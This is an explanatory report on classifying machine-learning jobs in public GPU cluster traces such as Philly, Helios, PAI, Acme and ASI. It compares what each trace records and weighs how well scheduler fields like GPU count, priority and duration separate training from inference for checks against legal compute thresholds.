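# Classifying machine-learning jobs from public GPU cluster traces

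## GPU clusters, job records and what a regulator wants to know

A GPU cluster is a group of servers, linked by a fast network, that do most of their work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. Companies and universities use these clusters to build and run machine-learning models, usually with many people sharing one cluster. Each piece of work that a user submits is called a job. Software on the cluster keeps records of every job, and a published set of these records is called a trace. Microsoft has published traces from its Philly service, Alibaba from its PAI and ASI systems, the Chinese AI company SenseTime from Helios, Shanghai AI Laboratory from Acme, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from its Supercloud.

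Workload classification means using such records to work out whether a job trained a model or ran a finished one, what kind of model it was, and how large. Cluster operators do this to run their machines better. Regulators are interested because several laws now attach duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) points out that oversight of that training often relies on what AI companies report about themselves. Hardware records could be used to check those reports if the classification is good enough.

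### The life of a job

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a job passes through Philly, a cluster that trained models for Microsoft's product groups. The user states how many GPUs the job needs and supplies a container, which packages the training code with the software it depends on. The scheduler, which decides when and where each job runs, adds processor cores and memory in proportion to the GPUs. It then puts the job in the queue for the user's group, which has its own quota.

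A job that needs one GPU can start when one is free, but a distributed job needs all its GPUs at once because none can proceed alone. Starting them together is called gang scheduling. Philly's scheduler also tries to pack the GPUs onto as few servers as possible, close together on the network. It collects free GPUs for two or three minutes, releases them if it hasn't found enough, waits two minutes and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, it accepts a more scattered placement. A job's waiting time and location therefore depend partly on how crowded the cluster was, which matters when using them to infer what kind of job it was.

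While a job runs, monitoring software samples the hardware, and the readings are called telemetry. On Philly, it logged processor, memory, network and GPU use on every server once a minute. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASI samples every running task every 20 seconds. An ASI job consists of one or more tasks with different roles, and each task runs as one or more instances. Part of the ASI data comes through NVML, the library that the chipmaker NVIDIA provides for reading a GPU's built-in counters. The program also prints its own messages, such as error reports. A Philly job ends when it passes, when the user kills it, or when it has failed more often than the scheduler will retry, in which case it counts as unsuccessful.

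Each job thus leaves three records:

- The scheduler log holds the arrival time, the number of GPUs requested, the GPUs the job received and its final status.
- The telemetry shows how hard each piece of hardware worked, but not for whom. Jeon and colleagues had to join it to the scheduler log to see what any one job was doing.
- The program log comes closest to showing what the code did.

Operators generally publish the scheduler log and some of the telemetry, with names removed, but not the program log. Alibaba also includes job and model types that its users supplied. These can serve as labels, which record a job's true type and are needed to check a classifier's predictions.

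Heim and colleagues found that companies renting GPUs to outside customers already hold billing records, which show the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, as well as power and network readings for the cluster. Some also collect readings from inside each server. Their systems are designed so that they normally can't see customers' code and data.

Microsoft and Alibaba released their traces to help people who study scheduling. Jeon and colleagues hoped theirs would inform "scheduling research for machine learning workloads", and Li and colleagues wanted to make cluster management more efficient. Regulation is a second use of such traces. A scheduling researcher needs to know how many GPUs a job held and for how long, but can often do without knowing what it computed. The users whose jobs were recorded also had no regulator to hide from.

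### What the hardware does in training and in inference

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training takes thousands to millions of iterations, each with the same phases.

In the forward pass, the GPU multiplies a batch of examples through the model's layers, one after another, to get a prediction for each example. It keeps each layer's intermediate results in memory. The program compares the predictions with the right answers and computes an error. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and uses the stored results to compute the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

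If several GPUs are training one model together, they must now exchange gradients. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, so the copies would diverge without the exchange. The exchange increases network traffic, and the arithmetic units may sit idle until it finishes. The parameter update comes last and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It needs little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory. The same steps then repeat with the next batch.

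These phases should be visible in the telemetry. Memory holds the parameters, their gradients, the intermediate results and usually some running averages for the update, which together take several times as much space as the model alone. Network traffic comes in regular bursts. The work continues day and night because it depends on a stored dataset rather than user requests. But an iteration may last a second or less, so a monitor that reports once a minute averages out the variation within each iteration.

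Inference runs a trained model without changing it, so it needs only the forward pass. It has no gradients to compute or exchange, and the GPU can discard most intermediate results immediately. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, which leaves the compute units idle. Online inference, or serving, answers live requests, so the hardware also sits idle when few requests arrive. Offline inference processes stored batches, for instance to test a model or generate data.

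Li and colleagues saw much of this on ASI. SM utilization, a measure of how busy a GPU's compute units are, rose and fell with the time of day for online inference but not for training. Servers that ran only training had the heaviest network traffic.

These differences are tendencies, and each has exceptions. Inference also produces heavy traffic between servers when a model is too large for one server. Offline inference with a long queue of work can keep a GPU as busy as training does. A training program that waits on slow storage can leave its GPUs idle. Jeon and colleagues list this among the reasons for low GPU utilization (the share of time in which a GPU runs any work at all) on Philly.

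### Four questions about a job

Someone who asks what a job was may want to know whether it was machine learning, whether it trained a model or ran one, what kind of model it was, or how much computation it used. The evidence and the legal relevance differ for each question.

GPUs also render graphics and run scientific simulations, so a job on a GPU cluster may not be AI. Heim and colleagues think that observable properties of the work can probably distinguish AI jobs from these other uses. No threshold law explicitly requires this distinction, but a monitor that cannot make it will count weather simulations as AI.

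Heim and colleagues go beyond training and inference, dividing AI work into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They think compute providers can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference using data they already have. This report counts fine-tuning as training because it changes the model's parameters. The American state laws also count the computation used for fine-tuning.

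They are more doubtful about checking a model's architecture, which they think will almost always require knowledge of the customer's code or data. Yet they also cite classifiers that distinguish ten architectures using only hardware readings. These two points are compatible because picking the most likely family from a short list of known ones is much easier than confirming what a customer claims to have built, especially if the customer has a reason to lie.

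The amount of computation is unusual because a regulator can get a useful answer about it without knowing the other three. A provider that knows which GPUs a customer held, and for how long, can calculate the most that customer could have computed on them. If that maximum is below a legal threshold, no single run on those machines crossed the threshold, whatever the jobs were. The maximum doesn't include work the customer did at other providers.

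### The thresholds in law

Laws measure training computation in operations, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, gives a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training computation exceeds this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold.

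California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definition. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

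| Rule | Training computation | H100 GPU-hours, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | above 10^23 FLOP, plus a test of what the model generates | 83,000 |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | above 10^25 FLOP | 8.3 million |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier model | above 10^26 operations | 83 million |

A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated for one hour. The last column assumes NVIDIA H100s running at 34 percent of their peak speed, which is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the fastest common version. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 38,000 GPUs for 90 days. Heim and colleagues also assume 34 percent and 90 days but arrive at around 60,000 GPUs, presumably because they started from a lower peak. Either figure gives a sense of scale, but such estimates depend heavily on the peak speed assumed.

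The largest generative-AI job in the ASI trace used more than 800,000 GPU-hours. If all of those hours had been on H100s running at 34 percent of peak, the job would have used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Regulators care most about the initial training of the very largest models. Li and colleagues note that the trace leaves out this training, which typically runs on dedicated clusters.

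So the laws apply mainly according to how much computation went into training, which means the difference between training and inference matters too. The kind of model also matters, because the laws define which models they cover. The three states define a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training exceeded 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) quotes the Commission's example of a speech-transcription model that exceeds the figure but does not qualify. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement will be based on them.

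Some of what the laws require is hard to find in any job record. Their thresholds apply to a model, which may be the product of hundreds of separately recorded jobs on several clusters. The state definitions add the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and then learns from scores for them, so much of the computation that counts toward the total is physically inference. California and New York also cover a developer who has started a run and intends to use enough computation to cross the threshold, but sensors can't measure that intent.

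None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The duties fall on developers, not on cluster owners. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Interest in outside checks has continued since then. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. In the EU, the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines how to estimate training computation from hardware or a model's parameters, and possible ways to verify declared and undeclared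 runs.

### Classifiers and their errors

A workload classifier is a rule or statistical model that assigns a job to a type based on its records or telemetry. It can be as simple as a cut-off on the number of GPUs. A common statistical choice is the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on a job's readings, and an algorithm builds it from a random sample of the labelled examples. The forest assigns a new job the type reached by most of its trees.

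We judge a classifier by comparing its predictions with the labels. Suppose a cluster ran 10,000 jobs, including 100 large training runs that a classifier was meant to flag.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All other jobs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 585, or about 15 percent. An inspector who followed up every flag would waste more than five visits in six.

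This classifier is correct for 95 percent of all jobs, but large training runs are so rare that a classifier that never flagged anything would be correct for 99 percent. If large training runs made up half the jobs, the same recall and false-positive rate would yield a precision of about 95 percent. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

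## Choosing a public trace: what each one records and omits

Testing a classifier requires labelled jobs. If the classifier uses telemetry, the test also requires hardware readings that can be matched to those jobs. Few public traces provide all of this. Most public traces accompany a research paper, and operators have often analysed more data for the paper than they released.

The table compares six traces. Where a trace's public files differ from its paper, the table uses the files. P100, V100, T4 and A100 are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The P100 belongs to the Pascal chip generation and the V100 to Volta.

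| Trace | Operator and period | GPUs | Jobs | Hardware readings | Labels | Missing from the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Microsoft, August to December 2017 | 2,490, model undisclosed | 117,325 (96,260 in the paper) | Every minute | None, but every job is training | Program output, network readings, names |
| Helios | SenseTime, April to September 2020 | 6,416, Pascal and Volta | 3.36 million, of which 1.58 million used GPUs | None | None | Any measure of how hard the GPUs worked |
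| PAI | Alibaba, July and August 2020 | 6,742, mainly T4, P100, V100 and older models | 1.26 million | One summary per instance, from readings every 15 seconds | Application name for about 9 percent of instances | The readings themselves, names, true dates |
| MIT Supercloud | MIT, 2021 | 448 V100s | Over 3,000 with labels, many more without | About ten a second from each GPU | Model family, for the small labelled part | Users' identities |
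| Acme | Shanghai AI Laboratory, March to August 2023 | 4,704 A100s | 880,740 (1.09 million in the paper) | Every 15 seconds, by server | Type of language-model work | Nearly a third of the GPU jobs, program output, which servers each job used |
| ASI | Alibaba, six months of 2025 | 155,410, from NVIDIA and unnamed makers | 14 million | Collected every 20 seconds | Job type and model type | Pre-training of the largest models, chip makers' names, detailed priorities |

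### What the operators released and what they kept

The Philly release contains more jobs than the paper about it, but fewer kinds of data. Jeon and colleagues studied 96,260 training jobs over 75 days, from October to December 2017. Microsoft Research's *philly-traces* begins in August and lists 117,325. In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) dropped the first two months because those months contain far fewer jobs and the jobs look different. This left 103,467 jobs. Anyone comparing two studies of Philly should check that they cover the same dates.

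Microsoft's five files contain a log of jobs, the utilization of each GPU, the processor and memory use of each server, and a list of machines. They omit the program output and network readings that Jeon and colleagues had collected. The machine list gives the memory of each GPU, either 12 or 24 gigabytes, but not the GPU model. The missing model matters for estimating computation because Weng, Xiao and colleagues, in *MLaaS in the Wild* (2022), put the performance of newer GPUs at 1.1 to 8 times that of older ones.

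In the Philly release, GPU readings can be matched to jobs because the log names every server and GPU that a job held, and Philly never ran two jobs on one GPU. In Microsoft Research's sample entry, a job held all eight GPUs of one server for almost 54 hours, so the utilization file should contain about 3,200 readings for each GPU over that period. The processor and memory readings are harder to match to a job because they describe a whole server, which several small jobs could share.

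For Helios, Hu and colleagues worked from the log of SenseTime's job scheduler, Slurm, and from the daily settings that divided each of the four clusters among the company's groups. The trace therefore records what each job asked for, what it received, how long it ran and how it ended. Those fields can reveal a fair amount about a job, but SenseTime published no hardware telemetry for Helios, so a classifier that needs it can't use the trace.

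Alibaba collected readings from PAI every 15 seconds but published only summaries. Its *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021) has one row per instance, with averages over the instance's whole life, plus the maximum for memory. An instance that kept its GPU 17 percent busy throughout therefore has the same utilization figure as one that used its GPU at 100 percent for a sixth of the time and left it idle for the rest. The median instance ran for 23 minutes, according to Weng and colleagues, so a single average replaces about 92 readings. A classifier can still use the general level of activity, but it can't detect the regular bursts of traffic that training produces.

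Alibaba replaced names with codes and shifted every timestamp by the same amount, chosen to keep the hour of the day and the day of the week correct. Someone using the trace can still see whether jobs arrive during working hours, but can't match them to an event on a known date.

The public Acme trace contains about 213,000 fewer jobs than its paper covers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers 1.09 million jobs, of which about 684,000 used GPUs. Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* lists 880,740, of which 470,497 used GPUs. Both include about 410,000 jobs without GPUs, so all the missing jobs are GPU jobs. The laboratory does not explain the difference in its description of the files. Proportions calculated from the public files may therefore differ from those in the paper, especially if the missing jobs were mostly of one type.

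Judging by the fields that Shanghai AI Lab lists, users can't match Acme's job labels to its hardware readings, which is a more serious problem for anyone testing a classifier. The trace has about 80 gigabytes of detailed readings, and the sample file has one column for each server's address. But the job tables give only the number of servers that a job used, not which ones. A job that held almost a whole cluster would be an exception, since most of the readings at that time must belong to it.

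Li and colleagues released what they call a sanitized version of the ASI trace. They replaced the names of non-NVIDIA chip makers, whose chips make up at least 59 percent of the GPUs, with labels such as XPU-A. They also reduced job priorities to two levels, high and low. Their paper describes readings every 20 seconds for each running task, but the released files may not include them, since Alibaba also had detailed readings for PAI and published averages. A researcher who needs the full series from ASI should check that the files contain it before designing a test around it.

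Operators have reasons for these cuts. The *TRACE artifact* contains the code and results of a study of what an auditor can learn from data-centre telemetry. The researchers withheld the raw readings because the cluster's operator had agreed to the study but not to publishing the readings. They also withheld a cloud provider's account records, reasoning that unusual hardware, times and costs could identify a customer even without names. By the same reasoning, very large training runs are probably among the hardest jobs to publish safely, because so few organisations carry them out.

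### Who supplied the labels

PAI mixes training and inference jobs, and nothing in its records reliably separates them. Weng and colleagues explain that the scheduler had information only about the containers in which programs ran, not about whether the code inside was training a model or using one, or which machine-learning software it relied on. To provide clues, they examined some jobs by hand and recorded the application.

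About 9 percent of instances carry a tag such as "ctr", for predicting whether a person will click on an advertisement, or "bert", for the language model BERT. Alibaba based the tags on inputs users had customised, such as scripts, command-line settings and data sources. The tags help identify the model a job used, but they don't establish whether the job trained that model or only ran it.

Alibaba also did not choose the tagged jobs at random, so a classifier that works on them may do worse on the other 91 percent. Weng and colleagues found that 65 percent of tasks ran at least five times during the two months. If copies of the same job appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising jobs it was trained on. A second tag marks instances with similar inputs as repeats, so a tester can use it to keep all copies of a job in either the training data or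 the test data.

Task names also hint at whether a job is training or inference. Alibaba describes "ps" (parameter server, a program that stores and updates a model's parameters) and "worker" as roles in a training job, and "evaluator" as a role in an inference job. But most jobs have only one task, and its name can be uninformative, such as "tensorflow", a software library used for both training and inference.

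*ATLAS* is a later, cleaned version of the PAI trace for scheduling research. Its "ground truth" is how long each job actually took, which is useful to predict for scheduling but doesn't help check whether the job was training.

ASI's users supplied job and model types, which are much better labels. Li and colleagues divide the jobs mainly into training, online inference, offline inference and development. The model types are generative AI, recommendation, computer vision, embedding (models that turn text or images into lists of numbers for comparison) and models still under development. Because these labels did not come from the hardware, a researcher can fairly compare them with the predictions of a classifier that reads only telemetry.

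These labels still contain any mistakes users made, and the categories are broad. Training combines full runs from scratch, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that uses fewer resources by training only a small set of added parameters. Development covers interactive sessions for trying out and debugging code. Some of those sessions probably train models, so a classifier that identifies one as training may be right even when its answer doesn't match the label. A careful test would leave development jobs out of the main score and report them separately.

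Each ASI job also has a priority, which reflects a choice about cost and reliability rather than what the job does. But users run nearly all offline inference at low priority, so a classifier given this field may learn Alibaba's pricing rules instead of anything about computation.

The laboratory's researchers assigned each job in Acme a type based on the division that submitted it and details such as its name. The types include pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model), supervised fine-tuning, evaluation and debugging, with "Other" for jobs they could not place. Another type covers all stages of developing multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, so it doesn't distinguish training from inference. The published trace omits job names, so outsiders can't check the labels.

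Acme's labels are also very uneven. Pretraining made up 3.2 percent of the roughly 20,000 GPU jobs on Kalos, the newer of the two clusters, or about 640 jobs. These jobs represent fewer distinct models, because developers often restarted a pretraining run after a hardware failure, so several recorded jobs can belong to one model.

The labelled part of MIT Supercloud records each job's model family along with detailed GPU readings. Researchers have used this small set to test how well a minute of readings identifies the family. No other trace in the table has both labels this specific and readings this frequent.

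Alibaba has published another trace whose job file names models, such as ResNet (for images), GPT and Llama. It covers two weeks of training in August 2023 on more than 800 servers. Alibaba released it with research on network congestion, so it also shows which servers each job used and how they were connected. It omits the jobs' detailed settings, so anyone estimating their computation or traffic has to assume them.

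### The missing pre-training runs

ASI leaves out the pre-training of the largest foundation models, so a classifier developed on it has to rely on examples of training from fine-tuning and mid-sized runs on a shared cluster. ASI includes enough real serving jobs for researchers to measure how often the classifier mistakes serving for training, but not how often it would miss a very large pre-training run.

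It might still do well on them, because a long run on thousands of GPUs should show the same cycle of computation and communication as a smaller one, perhaps more regularly. But Alibaba fills idle processors on its GPU servers with other work, and median SM utilization in training was 10 percent lower on the servers where that work dominated. A dedicated cluster would normally have no such work, and Li and colleagues note that it typically has the most advanced GPUs. A cut-off fitted to ASI could therefore be too high or too low for a dedicated cluster.

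Acme is the only trace in the table with labelled pretraining of large language models. The laboratory developed models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters and profiled the largest on 2,048 GPUs. Even if all 4,704 of Acme's GPUs had trained a single model for the full six months, at 34 percent of their peak speed, they would have performed about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

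The largest jobs in the older traces are even further below the systemic-risk threshold. Hu and colleagues report that the largest job on Philly used 128 GPUs and the largest on Helios used 2,048. So no one can use these six traces to measure how reliably a classifier detects a training run above that threshold. Any estimate of that reliability has to come from other data or from an argument that large runs resemble smaller ones.

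### Why logs of language-model requests do not help

Several newer traces of language-model use log requests but not hardware readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Microsoft's Azure trace covers more than 44 million requests over nine days, and BurstGPT covers more than 10 million requests over 213 days to a regional Azure service that runs OpenAI's models. These logs show when requests arrive, how long the answers are and how often the service fails, but not how busy the GPUs were, so a classifier that reads telemetry has no input. All the requests also come from inference, so there are no other job types to compare it with. Someone could still use the logs to build a test by replaying the requests on a real server and recording what the hardware does. Vercellino and colleagues made similar recordings,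 but from standard benchmarks. They measured the power use of NVIDIA H100s ten times a second during known training, fine-tuning and inference jobs, and published the results.

### Which questions each trace can answer

The company traces are hard to use for testing whether a classifier can tell machine-learning jobs from other jobs, because nearly all their GPU jobs were machine learning. SenseTime dedicated Helios to deep learning, and Shanghai AI Laboratory excluded its scientific-research clusters from Acme. MIT Supercloud serves university researchers with more varied needs, but its model-family labels don't cover the researchers' simulations.

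ASI is the best of the six traces for telling training from inference. It has labelled examples of training and of both online and offline inference, from the same operator and the same months. Philly has only training jobs, so a researcher can use it to measure how much training a rule catches, but not how often the rule mislabels other jobs as training. A rule that called every job training would therefore score perfectly on it. Helios and PAI contain both training and inference but don't label which jobs are which. Acme labels pretraining and evaluation, which is mostly offline inference, and researchers can use these labels to test rules based on scheduler records. It has no online serving, because the laboratory serves its models from a separate cluster.

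MIT Supercloud has the most exact labels for model type, but only for a small number of jobs on one type of GPU. ASI allows a much larger test with coarser categories, such as whether a model generates content or recommends products. The tagged part of PAI is usable with the precautions above. Acme is of little use for distinguishing model types because all the language models the laboratory developed there share the same basic design. Philly and Helios have no model labels.

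Every company trace gives the number of GPUs and the time, or enough to work them out. Calculating the maximum number of operations also requires the speed of the GPU. This is simplest for Acme, where every GPU is an A100. PAI gives a GPU type for each task but groups the oldest types together. In Helios, three of the four clusters used a single chip generation, and the fourth mixed two. ASI is harder because it masks some GPU names. Li and colleagues disclose the peak speed of XPU-A, which accounts for a fifth of the GPUs, but the speeds of the other masked chips, about two-fifths of the GPUs, remain unknown. Philly allows only a rough guess.

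None of the company traces lists the operations that a job performed, so researchers cannot use them to check an estimate more precise than the ceiling. The prospects for checking estimates of model size are slightly better. Li and colleagues sorted a month of serving jobs for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, by number of parameters. Models with up to 30 billion parameters accounted for 60.9 percent of the GPU-hours, and those with more than 100 billion for 4.1 percent. Alibaba therefore knows the size of the model behind at least some jobs. If the public files include that information, researchers could use ASI to test estimates of model size, but only for models in service.

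## Reading the scheduler's record of a job

Every trace in the comparison includes the scheduler's record of each job. Outsiders are more likely to obtain such records than hardware readings, because cloud providers already keep similar ones for billing. Some fields in the record correlate with job type within one cluster, though often because of users' habits or the operator's prices rather than the computation.

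### GPUs requested

Most training jobs are small, although the largest runs need many GPUs, so a high GPU count is not a reliable requirement for classifying a job as training. Weng and colleagues report that more than 82 percent of Philly jobs ran on a single GPU, and every Philly job was training. A rule that required at least two GPUs would have missed over four-fifths of them.

The missed jobs matter less if we count GPU time. Hu and colleagues found that single-GPU jobs made up more than half the GPU jobs in every Helios cluster but used only 3 to 12 percent of the GPU time. Jobs with eight or more GPUs were less than a tenth of the total but used around 60 percent of the GPU time. A regulator interested only in the largest runs could therefore ignore most small jobs, but would still need to know whether the large ones were training.

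In the Acme trace, evaluation jobs typically requested fewer than 4 GPUs and pretraining jobs often more than 100, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. On the Kalos cluster, pretraining made up 3.2 percent of GPU jobs and used 94.0 percent of the GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9 percent of the jobs and used 0.8 percent of the time. The average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. On the older cluster, Seren, which also ran fine-tuning and multimodal work, pretraining made up 0.9 percent of the jobs and used 69.5 percent of the GPU time.

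Even on Kalos, a size cut-off would misclassify some jobs. Jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 96 percent of the GPU time, which is more than all pretraining used, so some other jobs must have been that large. Debugging jobs are likely candidates because their GPU requests varied widely. Acme is also an easy test of the rule because it has no serving jobs to confuse with pretraining.

ASI does have them, and some span several machines. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, then writes the answer token by token (decode), which depends more on memory speed. Some services now run the two stages on separate groups of GPUs and send the intermediate results from one group to the other over the network. Li and colleagues found that these services together grew from an average of 1,041 GPUs a day to 3,841 over the six months of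 the trace, but these totals don't show how large any single service was. The largest models need several servers however the stages are arranged, and users often ask for those servers to be close together on the network, for serving as well as training.

A rule that classifies jobs with many GPUs as training therefore misses the small training jobs that dominate Philly and mislabels multi-machine serving jobs on ASI as training. Raising the GPU cut-off mislabels fewer serving jobs but misses more training jobs.

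A large GPU request also doesn't guarantee much computation. Ten of the failed jobs in Acme's error logs stopped because of syntax errors in their code. Their median request was 384 GPUs, and they ran for 0.7 minutes on average before failing.

The number of CPU cores requested per GPU also varies with job type. On ASI, the median was 16 for development, 11 for training, 8 for online inference and 4 for offline inference. The type of model may explain part of this difference. Generative models make up 98 percent of ASI's offline inference, whereas most of its online inference uses recommendation models, which do more of their work on CPUs. Among the online services, the median request was 24 cores for click prediction, 8 for BERT and 4 for Qwen, a generative model. A low request may therefore indicate a language model rather than offline inference.

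The GPU a job requests is another clue to the type of model it trains or runs. More than 99 percent of ASI jobs specify a GPU model, compared with 6 percent of tasks on PAI. Generative AI accounts for 92 percent of the work on ASI's H800s, which are among its most powerful chips, but only 16 percent on its older A10s. The choice of GPU doesn't show whether a job trained a generative model or ran one.

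### Gang scheduling

Jeon and colleagues write that distributed training needs gang scheduling partly because users choose their training settings for a specific number of GPUs, so the job can't simply begin with fewer. A request for gang scheduling might therefore look like a sign of training.

Gang scheduling is too common in practice to reveal much about a job's type. About 85 percent of PAI's instances required it, and the tasks they belonged to accounted for 79 percent of the demand for GPUs. PAI lacks reliable labels, so we cannot tell how many of these instances were training. Some clusters apply gang scheduling to everything. *Tear Up the Bubble Boom*, by Yang, Ye and colleagues, describes CloudBrain-I, a research cluster of about 1,100 GPUs at China's Peng Cheng Laboratory. Its scheduler starts all the tasks of a job together whether the job is training, inference or data preparation,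 so gang scheduling gives no information about job type on that cluster.

The number of instances that start together can also overstate how many GPUs a job needs. The largest reinforcement-learning task on PAI had over 1,000 instances, but most instances in such tasks run simulations on CPUs. This task requested only a twentieth of a GPU per instance, so 1,000 instances would need the equivalent of 50 GPUs.

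A gang-scheduling requirement is a little more informative when it is absent. If a job's parts can start at different times, the job is unlikely to be training one model on GPUs that exchange gradients at every iteration. It could still be training a model on a single GPU or running a batch of unrelated experiments.

### Duration

On ASI, online inference and training tasks run for about the same length of time, and both run longer than offline inference tasks. Development tasks run longest because programmers keep their sessions open. A short task is therefore somewhat more likely to be offline inference, but a long one could be online inference, training or development.

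The recorded length of a job can also differ greatly from the length of the training run it belongs to. In Acme, fewer than 5 percent of jobs lasted more than a day, and the median pretraining job was less than ten times as long as the median for other types. One reason is that hardware failures split long runs into several jobs. Jobs that failed because of a fault in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, had run for an average of 14.5 hours and a median of 2.6 hours. To find the length of the whole run, an investigator would have to link each job to the one that resumed it. This is at least partly possible. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified resumed jobs in the Acme trace to simulate recovery from failures.

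Philly has the opposite problem because its scheduler counts repeated attempts as one job. Hu and colleagues note that the longest Philly job lasted about 60 days over three attempts, although the successful attempt took about 25 days. Counting each attempt separately reduces the average duration from 7.9 hours to 4.8 hours.

Administrative limits also affect durations. Job durations in CloudBrain-I spike at eight hours because that is the maximum for debugging jobs. A classifier fitted to its records could learn that a job lasting exactly eight hours is probably debugging, but that rule would be useless on a cluster with a different limit.

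How a job ended gives a little more evidence of its type. On Helios, fewer than a quarter of jobs with 64 or more GPUs finished normally, and users cancelled roughly 70 percent. Hu and colleagues think users stop these long-running jobs early to save resources, for instance when the model is good enough or clearly going to be poor. A cancelled large job may therefore be training. But users also have to stop a serving job when they no longer need it, so cancellation would be weaker evidence of training on a cluster that serves models.

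### Priority

Priority has the strongest measured relationship with job type of the fields considered so far, but it is much better for identifying offline inference than training. On ASI, high-priority jobs cost more but keep their GPUs for as long as they need them, while the scheduler can take GPUs from low-priority jobs when a high-priority job needs them.

Li and colleagues report each job type's percentage of the workload and the percentage of each type at each of the two priorities. Multiplying these percentages gives the last two columns of this table.

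| Job type | Share of workload | High priority within the type | High-priority part of workload | Low-priority part of workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online inference | 54.6% | 99.6% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| Offline inference | 21.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 21.3% |
| Training | 19.5% | 94.1% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| Development | 3.4% | 99.6% | 3.4% | under 0.1% |
| Total | 99.1% | | 76.4% | 22.7% |

A low-priority job has about a 94 percent probability of being offline inference (21.3 divided by 22.7). A high-priority job has only about a 24 percent probability of being training (18.3 divided by 76.4), slightly above the roughly 20 percent for jobs of any priority. The increase is small because, although 94 percent of training has high priority, so does nearly all online inference, which is almost three times as common.

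The table leaves out a small "other" category, about 1 percent of the workload, because its priorities are not reported. If all of it had low priority, the 94 percent figure would fall to about 90 percent.

The calculation also works only if both sets of percentages use the same unit. They very probably do, because they appear side by side in one chart whose caption describes both as distributions of jobs. But that unit may be GPU-hours rather than the number of jobs. The paper's next chart, which shows model types, has a similar caption, yet the text uses it to support a figure in GPU-hours. If the priority chart also uses GPU-hours, the 94 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen low-priority GPU-hour went to offline inference, and the figure for jobs could be different.

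Someone looking for training on ASI could narrow the search by ignoring all low-priority work. This would remove about 23 percent of the workload and miss 5.9 percent of the training. That might be acceptable for a scheduling researcher, but it is riskier for a regulator, because low-priority jobs use 69 percent of the GPU-hours on the H800s, which are among the cluster's most powerful chips.

The rule would also be easy to evade. A training program can save its progress and resume after an interruption, and ASI already lets users specify how often their jobs save. A developer could therefore submit a training run at low priority to make it look like offline inference. The run would be interrupted, but it would also be cheaper.

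The link between low priority and offline inference depends on Alibaba's pricing. If Alibaba ended the discount, users might move offline inference to high priority without changing the computation. On Helios, all the jobs in a group's queue had the same priority, so the priority field couldn't be used to tell them apart.

Acme shows a similar pattern for a different reason. Shanghai AI Laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluation at lower priority on the rest. On most clusters, small jobs are easier to place and usually start sooner, but here evaluation jobs waited longest even though they were the smallest and shortest. A small job with a long wait in Acme is therefore more likely to be evaluation.

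### User

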